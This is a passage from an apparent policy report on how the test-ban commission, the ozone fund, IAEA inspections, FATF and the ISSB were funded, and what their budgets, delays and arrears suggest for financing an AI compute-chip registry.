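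Dividing the capital fund by the 301 stations installed by mid-2025 gives about $1.85 million per station, but costs vary widely. In 1997 the committee expected to pay $400,000 to survey a site in the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, when a typical infrasound survey cost $30,000. The United States later pledged up to $25.5 million, nearly 14 times the network's average cost per station, to rebuild the ocean station there, according to CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*.

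The commission's approved budget for 2025 was $139.31 million and it had 340 staff that July, or about $410,000 per post. This is far above the $200,000–300,000 estimated earlier for professional staff in Vienna or Geneva, mainly because of purchases and contracts. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records $96 million of these in that year, including payments to people who operate stations but are not on the commission's staff. A registry with no stations should cost less per post.

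The cost per post depends heavily on which spending is counted. According to the same report, the commission spent $157.96 million in 2025, more than its annual budget, because it also drew on its capital fund and on money from earlier years. That was $486,000 for each of the 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of the year. Without the capital fund and other multi-year money, the figure was $377,000.

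About two-thirds of the 325 staff worked on verification: 103 in the data centre's division, 78 on the stations, 33 on inspections and four on quality control. The other 107 handled administration, law, external relations and similar work. Members froze the 2026 budget at $139.31 million, which brings the total since 1997 to about $3.29 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate.

### Twenty years to reach 90%

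*Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) records how much of the network was in place at each of North Korea's six nuclear tests. In October 2006, almost ten years after the commission's founding, 180 of the 337 stations and laboratories (53%) were in place. The number rose to 252 (75%) by May 2009, after twelve and a half years, and to 302 (90%) by September 2016, after nearly twenty.

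Installation has almost stopped since then. The commission counted 300 installed stations in mid-2023 and 301 at the end of 2025. Of the 20 still missing, two were under construction, five were at the contract stage and 13 had not been started. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since the secretariat attributes its recent progress on stalled stations to political agreements and outreach.

The network was useful before it was complete. In 2006, with barely half the facilities in place, 22 stations detected North Korea's first test, and analysts narrowed its location to an area of 880 square kilometres. In 2009, 61 stations detected the second test and the area shrank to 265 square kilometres, although that explosion was also stronger. Later additions made less difference. The network gained 15 facilities between the tests of February 2013 and January 2016, which were similar in strength,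 but analysts located them to within 181 and 193 square kilometres.

Members could see results long before the network was complete, which helps to explain why they kept paying. A project that produced nothing until its last stage would have found it harder to secure funding at each budget negotiation. Tsunami warning centres also use the network's data.

### The bill for ageing equipment

Many stations date from the early 2000s. They are now wearing out, and spare parts are running low. In *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) classify 36% of stations as needing replacement or large-scale renovation, and warn that stations of the same age may fail at the same time. In a survey of station operators, Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco found that about 60% of sites might need infrastructure work, mainly on power supplies and housing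 (*Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*).

The commission has put off replacing some equipment by keeping it running beyond its expected life. Engineers call this backlog "technical debt" because delay tends to make the eventual repair more expensive. The 1997 plan included $2 million a year to renew the data centre's equipment. It also included an estimate of about $30 million a year to operate and maintain the stations, but no separate sum for replacing them.

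Replacing the stations might cost members roughly $28 million a year, if the $557.57 million already budgeted for them had to be spent again every 20 years. The commission spent $23.5 million from its capital fund in 2025. The true cost of replacement may well be higher, because much of the original equipment was bought at lower prices. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar assessed the network's needs over the 20 years from 2026 and concluded that there was a "critical funding gap".

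Performance has already slipped. Each station is required to supply usable data at least 98% of the time, according to *Support and Maintenance of the International Monitoring System network*. In 2022 only the infrasound stations met this on average, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023). By 2024 no type of station did, and the average had fallen from 91.7% to 87.8% for the main seismic stations and from 91.1% to 84.5% for the ocean stations. Age is not the only cause, since a broken undersea cable can put an ocean station out of service for a long time. In August 2026 the EU said that availability had remained high in the first half of the year.

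Members have so far found only temporary money for the problem. When the commission had $26.1 million left over from 2022–2023, they agreed to forgo $12.4 million of it, and $9.9 million of that went to the stations. They also froze the budgets for 2026 and 2027, which EU (2026) said would affect station upkeep. Some members also pay late. By the end of 2025, the commission had collected about 84% of that year's assessed contributions, compared with about 95% a year earlier. According to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), the United States had paid only part of its 2025 dues and had no recorded payment for 2026 by 21 June.

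### Costs that do not appear in the budget

The $3.15 billion leaves out what host countries spend on the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the 50 main ones. The commission pays to authenticate and transmit the stations' data, but the hosts pay for operation, maintenance and replacement, sometimes with help from donors. In 2022 the auxiliary stations supplied usable data only 83.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any station type. In 2025 the secretariat gave members options for the stations' future.

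Hosts can also reduce the commission's costs by exempting its equipment from tax and customs duty. The exemption normally depends on a formal agreement. By the end of 2025, only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one, and 42 of those agreements were in force. The commission sent 350 deliveries to 63 host countries that year, so slow customs clearance in even a few of them can keep stations from operating.

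Software has been the most valuable kind of donation, or at least the hardest to replace. After providing free software in the 1990s, the United States donated successive versions of a program it was developing for its own national data centre. The commission is building its new system for seismic, ocean and infrasound data on this program. *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 & 3 (RP2 & RP3) Cost Estimate Summary* (Prescott and Harris, 2014) estimated the project's cost. Norway and France have contributed to other software. These donations save the commission a great deal of money, but they make its schedule depend partly on the priorities of a donor government.

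Donors also give money, equipment and experts whose salaries they continue to pay. The EU has given more than €36 million since 2006, or about €1.8 million a year, which is less than 2% of the commission's current budget. Much of that money has gone to training and to stations in poorer countries. Voluntary money on this scale can fill gaps in the network but could not replace assessed contributions.

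### Decades of money without the right to inspect

The commission shows that states will pay for a provisional body for a long time. A state only has to sign the treaty to become a member, with a vote, access to the data and a duty to pay, so the United States has helped fund the system without ratifying. The arrangement has survived serious disputes. In May 2007 the United States, which was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, lost its vote over $38 million in unpaid dues, according to The Washington Times (2007). Yet the network gained 72 facilities between October 2006 and May 2009. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, soon after withdrawing its ratification.

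Despite this funding, the treaty is not in force. Only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it now count as having done so, one fewer than in mid-2023. Inspections remain unavailable, although the commission has prepared for them with large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, which CTBTO (2025) describes as the first two of their kind, and a third in Namibia in October and November 2026. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in the Namibian exercise, some playing the inspectors and others the state under inspection.

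In 2026, the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, says that data from the commission and other seismic networks are inconclusive. An explosion well below 500 tons can escape detection or look like an earthquake or conventional blast. An inspection might have settled the matter, but no state can demand one. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, instead wants nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites.

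The test monitoring network is also only one case, and an unusually favourable one. Before the commission existed, states had agreed on what the treaty would ban and how many stations of each type they needed, and they had a working prototype. Hosting a station also required little sacrifice, since a seismometer reveals few secrets about a country that is not testing weapons. A compute registry has no comparable agreement to build on, and a record of an owner's chips may reveal much about its business or military plans even when it has broken no rule.

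### How a chip registry would differ

A compute registry would need few, if any, sensors of its own. Its closest counterpart in Vienna is the data centre, along with some of the lawyers, administrators and diplomats around it. The data centre has about 100 staff and had an initial capital estimate of $9 million. If a registry used signals to check where chips were, it would need servers in many places, but it could probably rent space for them in commercial data centres, and it would not have to build anything like the Crozet Islands station.

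The registry's main difficulty would be that chips are easier to hide than explosions. A large nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the ground to stations in other countries, whether or not the state responsible cooperates. A chip in a warehouse gives off no such signal, and a working data centre can be detected mainly by its heat and electricity use, which do not show who owns the chips or what they are computing. The registry would therefore depend on reports, and some owners may want to evade export controls or keep a military project secret.

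In 2006, a half-finished network was enough to locate North Korea's nuclear test, because North Korea could not choose which stations its shock waves would reach. Owners who want to hide chips, however, can keep them in countries that have not joined the registry. A registry covering half of the world's chips might therefore miss most of those that matter, and it could badly mislead a government that treated it as complete.

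A registry could cover new chips much faster than the test-ban commission could install stations. The commission needed land, equipment and the cooperation of 89 host countries, and took nearly twenty years to install 90% of its stations. If manufacturers agreed to register chips at the factory, the registry could cover most new chips within a year or two. The registered share would then rise without further construction as older chips wore out or became obsolete. Until then, finding existing stockpiles would require the kind of access that test-ban inspectors still don't have.

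## Four other bodies that were funded in stages

The test-ban commission planned its data centre in phases but paid for it through yearly budgets. Four other bodies grew in different ways. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, set up a fund for a three-year trial and have refilled it every three years since. The IAEA's inspectorate expanded with its workload, spent nearly two decades on an almost frozen budget and then received an increase in instalments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, ran on temporary mandates for thirty years. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes rules on what companies disclose about climate and similar risks, started with money from host cities and donors.

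### An ozone fund on trial

The Montreal Protocol requires countries to stop making and using chemicals that destroy ozone. In 1990 its members decided that richer countries would cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant.

Nobody knew what this would cost in total. A 1990 working paper given to negotiators, now held by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, recommended that they not wait for a firm figure and that funding increase gradually as they learned more about the projects. Members roughly followed this advice. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, they created an interim fund for 1991–1993 and an Executive Committee to run it, and promised to review the committee's terms before the three years ended.

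The interim fund started at $160 million. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* allowed up to $80 million more during the three years if more countries joined the treaty, because each developing country that joined would bring new costs. Members had therefore agreed in advance on when the fund could grow and by how much.

Members used this provision within six months. In June 1991, at a meeting where China announced that it would join, they raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 June 1991 vol 193 c518W* (1991), a record of the British parliament. Thirteen other developing countries had joined since the previous year's meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

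In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/18*, members also ended the trial a year early by making the fund permanent from January 1993. They set that year's contributions at $113.34 million, compared with the $53.33 million a year originally planned. If the $40 million added in 1991 was spread evenly over 1992 and 1993, contributions for 1991 to 1993 came to $240 million, the ceiling set in 1990.

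Members also indicated a range of $340–500 million for the new fund's income in 1994–1996, promised that 1994 contributions would not fall below those of 1993, and ordered a review of the whole arrangement by 1995. They eventually adopted a budget of $510 million for those years, slightly above the range.

### Rules that protected donors and recipients

Only richer countries had to pay, and they divided the bill according to the UN scale, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists the pledges: $13.3 million a year from the United States, $7.1 million from Japan, $6.3 million from the Soviet Union and $3.1 million from the United Kingdom. Brazil, Mexico and other developing countries paid nothing and the United States paid no more than the ceiling, so every other contributor's share was about 18% higher than its share on the UN scale.

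A contributor could meet up to a fifth of its share by helping a developing country directly, as long as the help paid for compliance and came on top of its existing aid. This made contributing easier for governments that wanted some control over their money, but it left the fund with less cash to allocate by need.

Several financial rules limited the damage if contributions fell short. The fund could not commit money before receiving it. If its chief officer expected a shortfall over the three years, he could cut the approved budget to match the money coming in. The fund could carry unspent income into the next year and invest what it did not immediately need. These rules made it hard for the fund to run up debts, but they also let a late contribution delay a factory's conversion.

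Donors and recipients had equal weight in decisions. The Executive Committee had seven members from each group and examined every project with incremental costs above $500,000. If members could not agree, a decision needed two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so neither group could impose terms or spending on the other.

Treaty members have rarely needed formal votes. In July 2026, two Eastern European countries were competing for a seat on a different committee, which deals with compliance. According to a meeting record from the Ozone Secretariat, delegates heard that voting on the seat would be the first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's roughly 40-year history.

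### Three-year budgets and an estimate of need

The fund has been replenished regularly since 1994. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, an advisory body set up in 1990, estimates how much funding developing countries will need to comply over the next three years. All the treaty's members then negotiate the budget. The Multilateral Fund publishes the amounts adopted up to 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat has announced the amount for 2027–2029.

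| Period | Adopted budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 160.0 at the start |
| 1994–1996 | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 695.0 |

For thirty years from 1994, the budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million. That gave developing countries and industry an unusually steady source of money, but inflation reduced its value. Members adopted a budget of $540 million for both 1997–1999 and 2021–2023, although US consumer prices rose by about 80% between the two periods.

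Adding these budgets together would overstate what donors gave, because some of the money is counted twice. The record $965 million budget for 2024–2026 included $428.7 million in contributions and other income expected from the previous period and $10.7 million in interest, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. New contributions came to $525.6 million, or $175.2 million a year.

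The latest replenishment shows the value and limits of an independent estimate. Members set the terms of the study a year in advance, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) produced its assessment in May, and delegates examined it at a working meeting in July. By November, the estimate for 2027–2029 was between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports.

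Members then agreed on $695 million, which is 57% of the panel's low estimate and 41% of its high one. Of this, $360 million is new money, nearly a third less than in 2024–2026, and $335 million is carried over. The Ozone Secretariat still describes the package as adequate.

Donors can reasonably argue for paying less, since the $335 million equals more than a third of the previous budget. The fund's recent pace of approvals also fits the smaller sum. In July 2026 its Executive Committee approved $111.3 million for work in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). If the committee approved that much twice a year, the total would be about $670 million over three years.

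But slow approvals do not prove that the need is small. Some countries may lack the staff to prepare projects, and if so, giving the fund less money would not help them. The panel also expects needs to be $1.1–1.3 billion in 2030–2032, then fall to $600–700 million in 2033–2035. If its estimates are right, members have postponed some of the cost to a period that was already going to be expensive.

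### The secretariats are much smaller than the aid

Most of the Multilateral Fund's work has little in common with what a compute registry would do. The fund pays for equipment, training and the conversion of factories, and agencies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme carry out the projects. The fund's secretariat prepares decisions and checks proposals.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* gives the fund secretariat's provisional budget for 1991 as $7.465 million, 14% of the contributions planned for that year. Most of this was for work other than running the office: $2 million for studies of individual countries, $1.5 million for technical cooperation, and nearly $1.5 million for workshops and training. Pay for ten professionals and eight assistants was only $804,000.

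Without the studies, cooperation, workshops and training, the secretariat would have needed about $1.9 million, including a contingency reserve and UN overheads. That is roughly $4.4 million in 2025 prices, close to the estimate given earlier for the Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat.

The Ozone Secretariat, a separate office, does work more like a registry's. It organises the treaty's meetings and collects countries' reports on the chemicals they make, import and export. Members approved $5.85 million for the treaty's budget in 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks. The aid fund's average yearly budget for 2024–2026 was 55 times as large.

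So a proposal that cites the ozone treaty as a model could mean a budget of either about $6 million or more than $300 million a year. The smaller figure is a guide to the cost of collecting declarations and holding meetings. The larger one is relevant only if rich countries pay others to comply, for example by helping them build national registers or compensating them for limits on their data centres.

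### IAEA inspections and the long freeze

The IAEA was a permanent agency from the start. Its 1957 statute gave it the authority to inspect, and its members approved a regular budget of about $4 million for 1958. Inspections grew slowly because few states had agreed to accept them. The agency's first case was small, a shipment of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor in 1959. During the 1960s it wrote general rules for inspecting reactors and took over checks that the United States had made on nuclear exports.

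After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, member states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Previously, the agency had mostly inspected particular reactors or shipments. The agency drew up a model agreement for these states, and its inspectorate expanded through the 1970s as states signed. In 1971, members limited how much poorer countries had to contribute to the cost of inspections.

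This arrangement did not guarantee that funding would grow with the workload. In the mid-1980s the main contributors insisted on zero real growth, a policy that let the budget rise only with prices and lasted until 2003. During that time, inspectors took on the nuclear facilities of several former Soviet republics, investigated Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War and found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. In 1997 the agency's board also approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in the states that accept it.

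Voluntary contributions covered part of the gap. The United States, for instance, had supplied equipment and experts through a support programme for inspections since 1977.

In 2003 members agreed to a real increase of about $25 million a year, roughly a tenth of the regular budget, and phased it in over four years from 2004. Inspections received most of it. Spreading the increase made it easier for national treasuries to accept and gave managers time to recruit. But the increase came twelve years after Iraq had shown how much the old inspection system could miss. More recently members have returned to restraint, with zero nominal growth for 2026, as described above.

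Budget freezes affect permanent bodies as much as staged ones. The IAEA's budget was frozen even though it had a legal mandate, assessed contributions and staff with decades of experience. It had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's assessment every three years, which would have required members to consider a separate estimate of the work before setting the budget.

### Temporary mandates and borrowed evaluators

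The G7, a group of large advanced economies, created FATF in July 1989 and asked it to report by April 1990. FATF produced forty recommendations on time, covering measures such as checks on bank customers and reports of suspicious transactions. Its members then extended its mandate several times during the 1990s.

The later mandates ran from 1999 to 2004, from 2004 to 2012 and from 2012 to 2020. Members could have let FATF lapse when each one ended, but they never did. The 2004 mandate lengthened the term from five years to eight and included a review at the halfway point. In April 2019, ministers removed the end date but kept their own periodic oversight.

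Because FATF has no founding treaty, its members could change its work quickly, without parliaments having to ratify anything. In October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, they extended its remit to terrorist financing and adopted new recommendations on it. Each country still had to change its own laws.

The cost stayed low because members provided much of the labour. The OECD hosts FATF's small secretariat in Paris, but FATF is independent of the OECD, and its members share the secretariat's costs. To evaluate a country, FATF assembles a team of legal, financial and police experts whose governments continue to pay them. The secretariat supports the team, and all the members discuss the team's findings.

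FATF's budget therefore understates what its evaluations cost. As an illustration, if six experts each worked for four months on one country, they would supply two years of full-time work, worth $400,000–600,000 at the cost per post estimated earlier. Ten such evaluations a year would add $4–6 million of work that appears only in national budgets.

Borrowed staff can also make the work slow. FATF's fourth round of evaluations began in 2014 and took about a decade, so the findings on some countries were old before those countries were evaluated again. For the round that began in 2024, members planned a cycle of about six years. A compute registry could borrow staff for occasional reviews of national registers, but daily corrections to a database need permanent staff. States may also refuse to let a rival's officials see confidential records of their chips.

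### Start-up money without a successor

From the beginning, the ISSB was hosted by the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit that already oversaw the board writing accounting standards for companies in more than 140 countries. When the foundation's trustees consulted on a sustainability board in 2020, they made separate funding one of the conditions for going ahead, so that the new work would not take money away from accounting standards.

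The IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in November 2021. Public and private backers in Germany and Canada offered start-up money, and the board opened its main offices in Frankfurt and Montreal. In 2022 it absorbed two standard-setting organisations, along with their staff and some income from licences and training. It issued its first two standards in June 2023. By mid-2025 more than 30 jurisdictions had adopted them or were taking steps to.

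Despite that early success, the foundation has no permanent source of income. It has no members with a legal duty to pay, so it relies on contributions from governments, regulators and businesses, and on sales and licences. Charging more for the standards would raise revenue but could discourage countries from adopting them. Money from host cities also has a drawback, because a city that pays for an office expects the jobs to stay there, even if a single headquarters would be cheaper.

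Donors can also come to think that the new board competes with the host's older work for money. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, urged the foundation to prioritize stable funding for its accounting board. He suggested that the United States might otherwise reconsider a rule that lets foreign companies use the foundation's accounting standards in US markets. A registry hosted by an existing body could meet similar resistance if the host's members thought it was taking money from them.

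### Five ways to stage a budget

The four histories differ most in what has to happen before the next stage can begin.

| Body | Starting sum | Length of stages | Who decides on the next | Later amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | $160 million for 1991–1993, plus up to $80 million if countries joined | Three years | All treaty members, after an estimate of need | $450–573 million per period until 2023, then $965 million and $695 million |
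| IAEA inspections | Part of a regular budget of about $4 million for 1958 | Regular budgets, with one four-year increase from 2004 | The agency's board and member states | Growth in the 1970s, almost none from the mid-1980s, then about $25 million a year more for the agency |
| FATF | Members' payments for a small secretariat | Under a year at first, later five and eight years | Member governments | Modest budget, with evaluators paid by their governments |
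| ISSB | Pledges from host cities and donors, 2021 | Several years, depending on the donor | Each donor | Contributions, sales and licences that must replace the pledges |

A pilot works when it produces something members can judge. The interim ozone fund had approved over $9 million of projects by June 1991, and FATF produced its recommendations within nine months. For a compute registry, the equivalent might be a record of all new AI chips from two or three manufacturers, with a measured error rate. Members would learn much less from a pilot that only produced plans for a registry.

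Reviews of these bodies have covered different things. FATF's members used theirs mainly to decide whether it should continue and what it should do. The ozone panel estimates what specific obligations will cost, which makes it harder for donors to hide a cut. The IAEA's secretariat has to argue for its own needs, so members can dismiss its request as self-interested.

Funding triggers shorten the delay between a rise in a body's workload and a rise in its funding. The interim ozone fund could grow when countries joined, without new negotiations over whether the growth was justified. But the trigger had a ceiling, and members still had to approve the increase. An automatic trigger would be faster but riskier for treasuries, which is probably why it is uncommon.

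Hosting saves time but is not free. The ozone fund's secretariat was placed alongside the UN Environment Programme, and its chief officer started work in February 1991, a month after the fund opened. Its budget for that year included $859,000 for programme support, a charge of 13% on its other costs. A hosted body can also keep its own members and make its own decisions, as FATF does at the OECD.

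Cost-sharing gave the ozone fund and the IAEA a clearer claim on money than the ISSB has. Under the ozone formula, a rich country that joined partway through a three-year period paid for the rest of that period. A compute registry could easily copy this rule, which would remove one reason for states to delay joining until the start-up costs had been paid.

### Does staging build trust?

Advocates of staging argue that governments will risk a small sum on an untested body and pay more once they have seen it work. The ozone fund is good evidence for the first claim. Members who could not estimate the total cost still agreed on $160 million, with a time limit and strict rules on spending.

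The evidence for the second half is less clear. The fund's budget more than doubled between 1991–1993 and 1994–1996, but more developing countries had joined and they needed more help, so the increase could reflect a larger task rather than greater trust. The decision to make the fund permanent a year early and the promise that the next year's contributions would not fall are more persuasive, because donors were giving up chances to leave or pay less before they had to.

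FATF's lengthening mandates also fit the trust argument, but renewing them cost members little, and the September 11 attacks gave governments a strong reason to keep FATF whatever they thought of its record. The ISSB is a counterexample because it met its first deadline and many countries adopted its standards, but no one was obliged to contribute money.

Critics of staged funding object that a body is weakest when its work grows fastest, because its budget reflects conditions at the last negotiation. If the number of chips a registry recorded grew by 50% a year, a budget fixed for three years would have to cover 2.25 times as many registrations in the third year as in the first. Automation would absorb much of the increase, but staff would still have to handle disputed records, stolen chips and questions about ownership.

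The IAEA's history supports the worry about growing workloads, but staging did not cause its long funding freeze. Members ended the freeze with instalments they agreed in 2003.

The ozone treaty comes closer to what critics fear. Its members have a regular review and an expert estimate, yet in 2026 they adopted little more than half of the estimate's lowest figure. They have also been economising on the Ozone Secretariat, which they asked to prepare a zero-nominal-growth option for its 2026 and 2027 budgets. In November 2026 they agreed to try a shorter working meeting, software translation and some English-only meetings. At the same session they failed to agree on measures to improve data reporting and combat illegal trade in the chemicals the treaty controls.

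Countries have still phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty, and the fund has paid for compliance in developing countries through twelve budget periods. Occasional underfunding did not prevent that, perhaps because factories that had already converted had little reason to switch back. Underfunding would do more harm to a registry. If a staff shortage leaves ownership records out of date for a year, someone has to trace the chips again, and the ones that owners deliberately moved may be impossible to find.

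That difference is a reason to split a registry's budget. Members could guarantee, for the whole stage, the cost of keeping existing records accurate, and add a fixed amount for each further block of registered chips, up to a ceiling. The periodic review would then decide only whether to fund new duties, such as publishing analysis or sending inspectors. Donors would still control how far the body expands, and a failed negotiation would delay new work without damaging the register.

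## What happens when members pay late, cut back or leave

Even a guaranteed budget depends on members paying. Between 2023 and 2026, the IAEA, the United Nations and the World Health Organization (WHO) all had less to spend than their members had approved or planned, partly because some states paid late and partly because the United States stopped paying or left.

### Unpaid dues at the IAEA

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* (2024) that members had taken longer than usual to pay in 2023, causing an "unprecedented" shortage of cash. Members were behind again in May 2026, when they still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of their assessed contributions for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Yet the agency had used 99.8% of its 2025 regular budget, so it had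 committed almost all of the money before members had paid in full.

In June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Korea Times' opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) blames the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the dues and have increasingly paid late. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the United States was limiting its payments to two leading non-proliferation agencies.

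A government can fall behind on its dues and still make voluntary contributions to work it chooses. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of US spending authority, lists $95 million for such contributions to the IAEA but does not show how much the agency received.

### The UN runs out of reserves

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*, the budget largely follows a proposal to cut funding by 15% and posts by nearly 19%, and it abolished 2,900 positions. But IISD puts the total only $270 million, or about 7%, below the 2025 budget.

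A smaller budget did not solve the shortage of cash. By October 2025 the UN had borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, the reserve it uses while waiting for dues. It expected to start drawing on a second reserve that month, which would leave only spare cash from closed international tribunals (United Nations, 2025). Members paid 76.7% of their 2025 dues by the end of the year. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" by July (Massoud, 2026). A UN official told reporters that the organisation might have to close its New York headquarters by August.

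By 30 April 2026, 106 states had paid their UN contributions in full, up from 101 a year earlier. But the United States owed $2.04 billion of the $2.8 billion outstanding, and the UN had enough cash to meet its obligations only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

The UN's finances did not collapse. Members changed a damaging budget rule in June, and in September the United States paid $725 million and China $641.4 million, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Members still owed $1.46 billion for the regular budget at the end of September, and one state owed over 90% of it. The United States owed $4.26 billion including peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026),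 which summarises research for the US Congress.

Late payment and refusal to pay need different remedies. The UN official cited by Massoud said China had consistently paid everything it owed, though often late in the year. A loan or reserve can cover that kind of delay, but if a state never pays, the body has to cut its work or find another payer.

### The WHO after the US withdrawal

The WHO was more exposed because it got over 75% of its annual budget from voluntary contributions (Curl, 2024). The United States, which supplied nearly a fifth of the whole budget, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later.

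The loss of funding hurt some WHO programs more than others because donors had chosen what to fund. In 2024–2025, the United States provided 34% of the WHO's money for health emergencies, about half for tuberculosis, and 75% for HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. It also lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, according to 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*.

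Other donors replaced only part of the money, and some were making cuts too. Switzerland, the WHO's host country, pledged an extra $80 million for 2025–2028. China promised $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of a payment, according to 林. In May 2026 the WHO expected to have 90% of its reduced base budget, or about 71% of the $5.3 billion it had originally planned.

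The United States also left the WHO without settling its debts. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for that year. It still owes about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

### Technical bodies affected by US cuts

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, nearly half of them at the UN, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). Other technical bodies still have the United States as a member but no longer receive its money. The test-ban commission, for example, had no recorded US payment for 2026 by late June.

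The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which collects food statistics and helps countries improve farming, publishes unusually detailed payment records. By 31 August 2026 the United States, whose share of the dues is 22%, had paid nothing for the year. According to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), it owed a total of $156.2 million plus €102.0 million (the FAO bills in both currencies), about 57% of everything members owed. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia had not paid for 2026 either, though they had no older debts.

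The FAO has also lost voluntary aid from the United States and other donors. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that money shortages across the UN system have reduced food security monitoring. A compute registry that relied on continuous data collection would face a similar risk, because it could not fully recover missed observations even if the money arrived a year later.

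A member that stays but does not pay can disrupt planning more than one that leaves. When a member leaves, the others know they must cut the budget or contribute more. But the body keeps counting a debtor's dues in its budget without knowing whether they will arrive.

### How a body with a full budget runs out of cash

A hypothetical body has an approved budget of $24 million and spends $2 million a month. It starts the year with $2 million in reserve. Member A owes $9 million and pays in December, member B owes $5 million and pays in October, and the other members pay their $10 million between January and April.

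| Month | Received ($ million) | Planned spending ($ million) | Cash at month's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| February | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| March | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| April | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| May | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| June | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| August | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| September | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| October | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| November | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| December | 9 | 2 | 2 |

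Every member pays in full and the year ends with the reserve intact, but the body has no money left after June. A company might borrow from a bank to cover the gap, but the UN's rules forbid the UN to do so. If the hypothetical body had the same rule, it would have to spend less.

Managers have little room to cut spending because most of it goes to staff. Salaries make up about 70% of the UN's regular budget. At that share, the hypothetical body pays its staff $1.4 million a month. Even if it stopped all other spending in January, it would run out of money in September, just before B's payment.

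If A never pays, the body can spend at most $17 million, including its whole reserve, and it starts the next year with nothing. A rule the UN had until June 2026 would make this worse, because it required the UN to credit unspent money to its members even if the money had never arrived. Under such a rule, the hypothetical body would owe its members $7 million in credits and could collect only $17 million towards another $24 million budget. Member A would get about $2.6 million of the credits despite paying nothing.

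UN members agreed to a four-year trial in which the organisation returns unspent funds only when it has the cash. The UN had expected to return $1.5 billion within a year and now expects to return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. A new body should write this rule into its founding documents, because the UN took about 75 years to change its own rule.

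### Reserves, penalties and ceilings

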